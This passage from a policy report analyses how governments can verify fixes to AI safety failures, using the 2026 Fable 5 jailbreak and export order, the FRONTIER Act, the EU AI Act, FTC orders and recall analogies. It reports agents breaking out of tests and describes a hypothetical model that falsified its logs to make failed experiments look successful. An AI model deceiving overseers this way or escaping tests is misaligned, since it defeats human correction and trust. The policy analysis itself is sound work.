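However, these tests cover only what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, and other people might have got more with the same method. The NSA seems to have thought so, but the government has not published its review. Even a small gap in the safeguards was also a good reason to worry. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. If users could easily remove them, the public would have had the version Anthropic had decided to withhold.

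The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. A few weeks earlier, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on the military use of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes speculation that the government had singled the company out. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks denied this. If distrust over access to Mythos contributed to the order, changing a classifier could not have fully resolved the government's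 concerns.

### The repair and the government's retest

Anthropic's fix was an improved classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers which still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

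Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. In a Luta Security post, Moussouris argues that such restrictions mainly hurt defenders, because attackers can find the same flaws with open-weight and foreign models. Her argument is weaker for the most advanced attacks, which those models may not be able to carry out.

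CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If that was already true of the old safeguards, CAISI's opinion supports Anthropic's view that the order was unnecessary, but it does not show how much the new classifier improved on them. To judge the improvement, readers would need to know how often the technique worked before and after the change, how many variations CAISI tried and how many harmless requests each version blocked. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and even at that rate someone who keeps trying may eventually succeed.

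The government's terms for lifting the controls hardly mention the classifier. In a letter that Reuters saw, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Neither the letter nor the public statement sets a standard that a test could show had been met.

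Anthropic published more detailed promises. It says it will give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with the testers, and supply computing power for their research. When it finds a significant jailbreak, it will notify officials and hand over the new safeguard for independent testing. This is close to a permanent system for verifying repairs, but Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant, and no law requires it to keep the promise.

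To make that decision less arbitrary, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on added ability. A shared scale might have given the company and the government more specific points to debate on 12 June. But the companies drafting the scale will also be subject to its scores, so regulators should check it against their own cases before adopting it.

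### What the case shows about verified repair

The case shows that a developer can build a narrow fix, and a government body can test it, in less than three weeks, and that a government can restore access in stages. This is useful because opponents of mandatory checks often assume that a model would be unavailable for months.

Outsiders don't know how dangerous the original weakness was, so they can't tell whether withdrawing the model made anyone safer, or how much harm the order or the fix prevented. It is also unclear whether the retest ended the restrictions. CAISI's verdict, the negotiations and Anthropic's promises about future models all came before 30 June, and any of them could have been decisive. After the model's partial return, Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

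The public record is limited because the government published neither its order nor CAISI's full results. Bloomberg obtained the letter of 12 June and published it four days later. The letter would have been little help to an engineer because, according to Gizmodo, Lutnick mentioned no cybersecurity concern in it.

### Whether export law fits

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China. It based this letter on a rule about exports that might help foreign military intelligence services and on a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

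The main legal doubt is whether someone who uses an AI model over the internet has received an export. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power. The department could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

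No court has settled the question. A legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore use the same method again.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, would create a power designed for this purpose. Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in July. He and three other members had written to Lutnick in June, and section 8 answers most of the questions in their letter.

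The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and respond. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding that gave its factual basis and main reasons. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

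Each order would have to describe where the danger comes from, any corrective action that could remove it and the criteria for lifting the order. The developer could apply to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to reply. A developer that ignored an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

Suppose Lutnick had used section 8 on 12 June, and Anthropic had finished its new classifier and applied for release on 24 June. The reply would have been due by 8 July, eight days after the controls actually ended, so section 8 might not have brought Fable 5 back sooner. But Anthropic would have known on the first night what it had to repair, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. The Secretary need not publish a provisional order but must publish the reasons for lifting it,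 with redactions, so the public would eventually have seen those reasons.

Lutnick might have struggled to justify a final order. The risk would have had to reach the bill's threshold of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. When a model helps someone build a cyber weapon, the help counts only if it is "not publicly available". Anthropic would have pointed to the eight other models to argue that the help was publicly available. The government could have answered that the bill's separate exception for public information requires a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a rival's model would not qualify.

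The bill has several gaps that matter for repairs:

- It sets no minimum length for the chance to fix the problem, so a future Secretary could argue that 90 minutes was enough.
- It requires a technical assessment before a finding only if the Secretary has published methods for making one. A Secretary who never publishes any methods can skip the assessment.
- It does not require anyone to test the repair before the Secretary lifts the order.
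- An order covers modified versions of the model unless it provides otherwise. This stops a company from renaming a dangerous model, but an order that also banned internal use could stop engineers from running the model to repair it. The Secretary would need to exempt that work.

Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In his letter, Lutnick cited possible use by foreign military intelligence rather than such a risk, so a future administration could send a similar letter and argue that section 8 did not apply.

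### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market.

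Article 93 of the EU AI Act suits repairs particularly well because the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the provider before it requires anything. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. A company that then failed to carry out the repair could face a fine, whereas under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act a developer can abandon its plan with few consequences. But the EU AI Act doesn't set a deadline for the dialogue or require a fresh test before the Commission accepts that a repair is complete.

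The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after agents from both companies broke out of tests. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) notes that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could order a repair to a released model but not to the test environment where the failure occurred.

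### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) works more slowly but can watch a company for much longer. It enforces the law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include telling customers that a safety failure is fixed when it isn't. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

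Such investigations often end in a settlement that requires years of outside checks. For example, a 2012 FTC order required Facebook to have an outsider assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In 2019, some 16 months after opening a new investigation, the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a stricter order. Assessors now have to gather and test evidence themselves instead of relying mainly on managers' statements, and the FTC can reject or remove an assessor.

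An order of this kind is suited to a company that keeps announcing fixes that do not last, because the assessor returns every two years and the FTC can seek penalties if the company breaks its promises. It would be useless as an immediate response to a newly discovered jailbreak. Two years is also a very long interval for AI models, so the order would need to require a check after each serious failure as well.

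| | Export letter of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | EU AI Act | FTC order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Used and lifted | Bill | In force | Investigations under way |
| How fast it can restrict a model | Hours | Hours in an emergency | Probably weeks or months | Usually more than a year |
| Must the government describe the repair? | No | Yes, if one could remove the danger | It can make the company's own offer binding | Yes, in the order's terms |
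| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None fixed | Often 20 years |
| Who judges the repair | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | The Commission, with outside experts if it wants them | An outside assessor, then the FTC |

### Speed and due process

The strongest argument for the June order is that officials could not wait. Once one group of researchers has found a way around a safeguard, others may find it too, and the government had a warning from a credible company and an assessment from the NSA. A mistaken order would mean lost sales for Anthropic and a few weeks on an older model for its customers, while failing to act on a real danger might have let attackers damage hospitals or banks. It is reasonable to act first and examine the evidence later when waiting could do so much more harm than acting.

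That argument justifies a quick order but not a secret or unexplained one. Amazon's report already existed, so officials could have taken a few minutes to send it to Anthropic with a sentence stating which behaviour the company had to stop. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. When evidence is classified, officials can still describe the behaviour they want changed without revealing how they learned of it.

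A company also needs a way to challenge a mistaken order. Under section 8, a developer could apply for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The government would have to share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. But the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer, and no court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. A company that earns $10 million a day from a model could lose $450 million before a judge looked at the evidence. Allowing court review after two weeks would reduce that loss to $140 million and still let the government act overnight.

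Unexplained orders also affect companies that never receive one. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of partners the government had approved. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in President Trump's June executive order, according to S&P Global (2026). In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the administration, complained that the administration was willing to remove American models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly". A developer cannot prepare for a rule that officials make up case by case, and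 it may be slower to report a weakness if it thinks the government could respond by shutting down its product.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that a regime that expects perfect safeguards may be incompatible with having useful frontier models. An order that a company can end only by making jailbreaks impossible is in practice a permanent ban, so a government that wants a repair has to set an achievable standard.

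### Whether the government can retest a model

CAISI's work in June shows that the government can check one narrow fix quickly when the developer cooperates. It is less clear whether the government could check several fixes at once, or check one if the developer resisted. Kessler told Congress that his bureau leaves assessing models to CAISI. But the executive order divided the testing of new models among several agencies, including the NSA, instead of giving CAISI the central role. CAISI has also lost two prominent staff members, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

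The FRONTIER Act might not help much. It would give most of the work to the Under Secretary for AI Security, does not mention CAISI, and authorises no money for the new office. An earlier draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. Without comparable pay, the office would struggle to hire people AI companies also want.

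The 14-day limit for answering a request to lift an order makes the shortage worse. By the earlier estimate, four examiners would need ten weeks to check a new filter thoroughly. Finishing in two weeks would require 20 examiners, assuming they could divide the work evenly. With only four, the Secretary would have to decide on a fifth of the evidence, or refuse the request and leave a repaired model offline. The Commission could use its power to appoint outside experts to avoid this, provided that it has contracts with them before an emergency begins.

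Independence may be harder to secure than staff. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so in June the Secretary who had restricted the models also oversaw the body that tested the repair, while negotiating with the company over its future conduct. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would issue the order, appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation and decide whether the repair was good enough. A Secretary could ignore a favourable test out of dislike for the company, or a bad one to get a deal. Other agencies have interests too. The NSA, which pressed for controls on Mythos, was reportedly using the model for its own hacking operations.

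Publishing the test results would make such decisions easier to challenge. But days after the June executive order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety, so Anthropic announced the result of the test on its own product. CAISI could have released its failure rates and sample sizes without describing the jailbreak. The UK's AISI, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, could have given a second opinion from outside the Commerce Department.

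## Design choices that keep checks narrow and quick

Few people in government can test an AI model, so governments can't send examiners to check every fault. They can narrow the checks through five choices: which developers a rule covers, what triggers a check, how the response grows with the danger, who has to meet a deadline, and whose test results other authorities must accept. A rule that is narrow in one respect can still be broad in another. For example, the letter that took Fable 5 offline named only two models from one company, but it cut off every customer.

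### Computing power, revenue and spending

Legislators can't directly measure how dangerous a developer's models are, so they use thresholds to decide which developers a law covers. The most common threshold is based on the computing power used to train a model. More computing power has generally produced more capable models, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) advises regulators to update these thresholds as the technology changes and to combine them with other measures.

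The FRONTIER Act combines computing power with money in three tiers. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports on new models and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration |
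| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

A company moves up a tier only if it meets both financial tests. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier and would not need a safety framework, an audit or an IVO. If it used its models only internally, it would have no obligations to the government until it had a critical safety incident. Congress could close this gap by moving a company up if it meets either test. The change would affect few small companies, because a developer must also have trained a model above the computing threshold.

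Michigan's House Bill 4668 sets its threshold by spending alone. It would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending reflects a developer's effort better than revenue does, but outsiders seldom see a private company's accounts. Any sharp threshold also creates what Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls a "regulatory cliff", which gives companies near the line a reason to stay just below it.

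### Powerful models below the line

Staying below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has become easier than legislators expected. When the law passed, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Yet Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. His figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Counting later rounds of training, as the FRONTIER Act does, would therefore not bring these models under the law. A commenter on the post, estimating from outside the company, guessed that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are above the threshold and several of the Opus models are below it.

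Anthropic would be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the bill's threshold. But many of the bill's duties apply only to frontier models, because the bill defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in terms of those models. If a smaller Claude model below the threshold broke out of a test, the bill would not require Anthropic to report it or an IVO to judge the repair, and the Secretary of Commerce could not suspend the model under section 8. Extending these provisions to every model made by a covered developer would fix this, but the developer would then need a quick way to exclude harmless models.

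The bill also doesn't count the computing power used for a teacher model, so a small model trained on a large one's answers can stay below the threshold.

### Thresholds that can only rise

Section 3(f) of the bill lets the Under Secretary for AI Security raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, considering improvements in training efficiency. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it falls by a factor of 36 over two years. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need about 2.8 × 10²⁴. Even if the Under Secretary documented this decline, Congress would have to change the law to lower the thresholds.

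There is a reasonable case for letting thresholds rise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, projects that a fixed threshold will catch many more models over time, so regulators must either handle more models or raise the threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. They found that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year.

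Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on which risk concerns legislators. If they worry that the newest models can do things nobody has prepared for, it should rise as the most advanced models improve. If they worry about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it should fall as that ability becomes cheaper to produce. The Under Secretary needs the power to move the threshold in both directions, and the bill's 180 days' notice of any change would protect developers in either case.

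California officials cannot adjust SB 53's definitions by regulation because legislators removed the Attorney General's authority to do so, according to the California Assembly. Instead, the Department of Technology sends recommendations to the Legislature. In *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Legislature asks the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

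### Covering models by what they can do

A rule could cover any model with a dangerous ability, however much computing power was used to train it. The EU's AI Act partly does this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or reach. OpenAI's "critical" rating for hacking also depends on what a model can do.

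Such tests do poorly on California's criteria. A developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until after training. A model's skill at predicting text helps forecast its strength after initial training, as Kaplan notes, but not what later training will add. Test results also depend on the model's tools, how long it may work and how skilfully the examiner prompts it. A model that recognises the test may perform below its ability, and a developer that wants to avoid being covered may also hold back.

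| Basis for coverage | Known before training? | Simple to apply? | Can outsiders check it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Roughly | Fairly | With difficulty | Efficient models and those trained on another model's answers |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes | For listed companies | Rich laboratories with no sales |
| AI spending | Roughly | Only with accounting rules | Seldom | Cheap ways to train a strong model |
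| Measured ability | No | No | With access to the model | Abilities the test fails to draw out |
| A serious failure | No | Yes, if the law defines it well | When outsiders are affected | Failures nobody notices |

The last row suits checks on repairs best. To decide who must prepare safety frameworks or admit yearly auditors, lawmakers need a threshold that predicts which models might be dangerous. They don't need that prediction once a model has broken into another company's computers. The law could require a check after any such failure, whatever the developer's size, and limit what a small company pays. The standing duties would still depend on computing power and money.

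### Which failures trigger a check

SB 53 generally requires a report only after injury or catastrophe, which is why California did not consider OpenAI's July attack reportable. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, regards that gap as a mistake. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or loss of control over the model, even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but an agent that escapes a test and attacks another company would probably qualify.

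The bill's list of critical safety incidents doesn't include a jailbreak unless someone uses it to cause a catastrophe, so the bill would not have required a report of the failure behind the Fable 5 order. Requiring a report of every jailbreak would be impractical, because people constantly find minor ones. A workable rule would require a report only when a jailbreak provides a substantial gain in dangerous ability and there is evidence that it works reliably.

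### Severity classes in medical-device recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long matched its response to the severity of a fault. A recall is Class I if the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, Class II if it may cause temporary or reversible harm or has a remote chance of causing serious harm, and Class III if it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Recalls often involve repairing a device on site, so many are close to remediation in the sense used here.

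The company then has to check that the recall worked by asking customers whether they received the notice and acted on it. FDA rules set five levels of checking. The strictest requires the company to contact every customer, lower levels require it to contact 10% or 2%, and the lowest requires no contact. FDA staff audit some of these checks and decide when to close the recall.

GAO examined the FDA's recall system in *Medical Devices* (2011). Companies began 3,510 recalls between 2005 and 2009, and the FDA placed nearly 83% in Class II, so only a small minority received the most demanding treatment. But in many of the most serious recalls, companies could not find all the devices. FDA officials sometimes reached opposite conclusions about whether similar recalls had been effective, because the agency had no thorough criteria for deciding. An AI regulator that adopted severity classes without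 defining a successful repair would probably have the same problem.

A repair can also be faulty even when every customer has received it. In 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because the foam that muffled their noise could crumble. It fitted some ventilators with a different foam, and in 2022 it reported that the new foam could come loose. Asking hospitals only whether they had received a repaired ventilator would not have revealed this problem.

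The difficulty is reversed for an AI model that customers use over the internet, because the developer can easily update every customer's copy at once but will find it hard to prove that the repair works. Severity is also harder to judge. Doctors can usually estimate what a faulty ventilator will do to a patient, but the harm from a jailbreak depends on who learns of it and what they want. The severity classes would have to be based on how much ability the failure gives an attacker, as in the scale Anthropic is drafting with other companies.

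### Deadlines for repairing exploited software

A deadline works best when the person who must meet it already has the means to do so. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the US government's civilian computer systems, applied this principle in a November 2021 directive that created a public list of software flaws. A flaw goes on the list only if it has an official identifier, CISA has reliable evidence that attackers are using it, and users can take a clear action in response, such as installing an update.

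The directive gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with most newly listed flaws, and six months for those identified before 2021. CISA could set a shorter deadline when the danger was greater. In July 2025 it gave agencies one day to fix a flaw in Citrix equipment that many organisations use for remote access. The directive placed no requirements on the companies that wrote the software.

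CISA reported in September 2023 that agencies had dealt with more than 12 million instances of listed flaws. They fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on systems connected to the internet. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), the security company Bitsight found that organisations of all kinds took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Part of the difference must come from the choice of flaws, because those on the list are the ones people have most reason to fix. Federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. Outside government, where the list has no legal force, many systems still remain exposed for months.

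CISA sets a deadline only once a remedy exists. With a new failure in an AI model, the developer usually has to invent the remedy, and a deadline of a few days would push it to block far more than necessary. A better rule would give the developer a day or so to contain the danger, by withdrawing a feature or limiting who can use it, and several weeks to finish a repair that an outsider can test.

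Checking a fix also takes much less work for ordinary software than for an AI model. A scanner can read the version number on thousands of computers and list those that still need the update. An AI model's new version number shows only that the developer changed something, so an examiner still has to test whether the change fixed the fault. The closest equivalent to a scan is rerunning the saved cases that exposed the original failure.

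### Airworthiness directives and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, handles repairs that are both urgent and hard to judge. When it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive identifying the aircraft, the inspection or repair they need and the time allowed. Nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. An airline can propose a different remedy, which the FAA can accept if it provides an acceptable level of safety. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act has no provision for alternative remedies, although one would address the worry that an IVO might recommend the wrong repair.

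The FAA's treatment of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a narrow response can go wrong. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused automatic software on a Lion Air MAX to push the nose down repeatedly, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The directive left the software unchanged while Boeing worked on a new version. The agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

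The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, and the grounding lasted 20 months. Before each plane could return to service, its operator had to install new software that compared readings from two sensors, change some wiring and make a test flight, and its pilots needed new training. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Properly testing in late 2018 whether pilots could follow the instructions with several alarms going off at once might have exposed the weakness of the first remedy at a tiny fraction of that cost.

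The FAA handled a later MAX failure much faster. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. The next day the agency grounded the 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, and on 24 January it approved a procedure for inspecting them. Airlines began flying them again two days later, as each one passed inspection. The grounding could be short and narrow because the fault was in a part that a mechanic could see and measure. Most failures in an AI model's behaviour are more like the earlier MAX failure, because the repair depends on an assumption about how a system or its users will respond.

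Speed and certainty are both harder to achieve in AI than in aviation. An aircraft design stays much the same for decades, while a model may change several times a year. Flight recorders gave investigators a precise account of both MAX crashes, but an AI developer may not have kept the records needed to replay a failure. Attackers also look for ways around a repair to a model, whereas the physical conditions an aircraft faces don't adapt to its repairs. However, a developer can restore an earlier version of a model within a day, which airlines can't do with a fleet.

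Before the 737 MAX crashes, foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the design. Afterwards, the European regulator reviewed the repair itself and cleared the aircraft ten weeks after the FAA did. Other countries took longer. An AI developer could face similar separate reviews and delays if one authority approved a repair that later failed.

### Overlapping duties

A developer that loses control of a model may already have to report it in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, under different deadlines. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Ziosi and colleagues note in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* that California's law inspired the other two. Sending several short notices about one incident is a nuisance, but a large company can manage it.

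If three states and the EU each required their own ten-week, $2 million check of a repair, the developer would pay $8 million instead of $2 million, and the checks would take 40 weeks if they ran one after another. This burden is still hypothetical, because none of the three states yet requires an outside check of a particular repair. Reason Foundation warns that compliance will be difficult if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions, and recommends that all states follow the same national and international standards.

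Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. According to the summary from Representative Trahan's office, the section would displace SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, among other laws. It would also block most of California's proposed Assure Act, and the mandatory testing that the Governor of California announced as a next step in November. SB 813 might survive, because it requires nothing of developers.

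The best argument for letting federal rules override state ones is that a hosted model reaches every state at once, so a fault in it is a national problem. One federal office could also bring together experts whom 50 states would otherwise compete to hire. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules.

But the override is broader than the federal duties that would replace state law. The federal duties apply to frontier models, while the override covers rules about catastrophic risk from any AI model. So states could not require a report about a powerful model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, and the federal government would not require one either. The override also expressly stops states from requiring reports on a "material failure of a safety mitigation", which the federal list of reportable incidents omits. As a result, a company might not have to report a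 serious jailbreak to either a state or the federal government. And nothing in the bill would end the override if a court struck down the federal duties or if Congress never funded the office that enforces them.

Congress could avoid duplication by overriding a state rule only where a working federal rule covers the same model and the same kind of failure. SB 53 already does something similar for incident reports by letting Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard instead of its own. For repairs, a state or the EU could accept another authority's test unless it found a specific defect, such as too few attempts or the wrong version of the model. In that case, it would order only the missing test.

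### A bypassed filter on a public model

Suppose a university team finds a way to word requests so that they get past a public model's filter against hacking. It works in 70 of 100 attempts, and the developer confirms this the same day. The first step is to establish what an attacker gains. If older models that anyone can download give the same help, the developer can repair the filter while the model stays in use, then publish the failure rate before and after the repair. A regulator only needs to spot-check the result.

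If the model gives much more help than anything else available, the lightest adequate response is a partial restriction followed by one outside test. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce limit an order to particular users, purposes or ways of reaching the model, or to use without specified safeguards. The restriction could not rely on the filter that had just failed, so for a few days the developer would have to block a wider range of requests or reserve the model's coding tools for customers whose identity it had checked.

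An outside team would test the old and new filters with the original method and several hundred variations. If 600 genuinely different attempts all failed, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of such attempts would succeed. It would also send each filter 2,000 harmless coding requests to see how many it blocked. If use of the model were worth $10 million a day and the restricted uses made up 5% of that, restricting them for a ten-day test would cost $5 million, compared with $100 million for a full withdrawal. Under the delay rule, the partial restriction is worthwhile at a twentieth of the expected harm needed to justify a full withdrawal.

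### Deception in a model used only inside the company

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to run experiments, and staff discover that in 12 of 6,000 tasks the model altered its logs so that failed experiments looked successful. No customer has used the model, and no outsider could have noticed. Under the FRONTIER Act and SB 53, the company would have to report this only if it judged that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

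The company should first store the logs where the model can't reach them and stop it from working unsupervised on anything important. An outsider can check the first measure by trying to alter the logs with the model's permissions. The company would need to withdraw the model only if it could do serious harm even without those permissions.

Checking a retrained model requires someone who already has access, so an embedded assessor is the lightest option that would work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to admit such assessors from several organisations. The assessor would replay real tasks from the company's records, because the model might recognise invented ones. The original failure rate was 0.2%, so the assessor would need about 15,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen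 at least tenfold. At $100 per task, this would cost $1.5 million.

The assessor could report the evidence to a regulator and only the conclusion to the public. METR worked similarly at Anthropic in October. It was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence. No regulator received the full evidence on the public's behalf, but a law could change that.

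With a clean result, the assessor could show that the model rarely alters logs in work like this and that the company would notice if it did. The assessor should certify only those two claims, because no existing test can show that a model will never deceive its developer in untested circumstances. For the same reason, the company should keep the protected logs after the repair.

### A flaw in a model whose weights are public

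Suppose a developer published a model's weights six months ago, and people have since downloaded hundreds of thousands of copies. The developer can fix a flaw in the model and let an outsider test the new version, but it can't change the copies people already have. Whether that matters depends on who the flaw harms.

If the model writes code with a hidden security hole, its users are the victims and will want the new version. The best response resembles a software update combined with a recall. An outside tester confirms that the new version no longer creates the hole, sites that offer the old version remove it or mark it as unsafe, and the government sets a deadline for its own agencies to switch. A few large hosting services may account for most of the use, so the developer could contact all of them and a sample of the remaining users, as a medical-device company does. These steps would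 verify the repair and measure how widely it had been adopted, though some old copies would remain.

If the model gives useful instructions for making a biological weapon, the people who want those instructions will keep the old version. An emergency order would not stop them, because under section 8 it would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not a stranger running a downloaded copy. Safeguards trained into the new version would also offer little protection, because users who have its weights can often remove the safeguards with further training.

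No intervention could verify a fix in this last case, because nobody could control the dangerous copies. The government could still check other defences, such as whether companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and refuse dangerous sequences. The useful time for an outside check of the model itself is before the developer publishes the weights, while it can still keep a dangerous version private.
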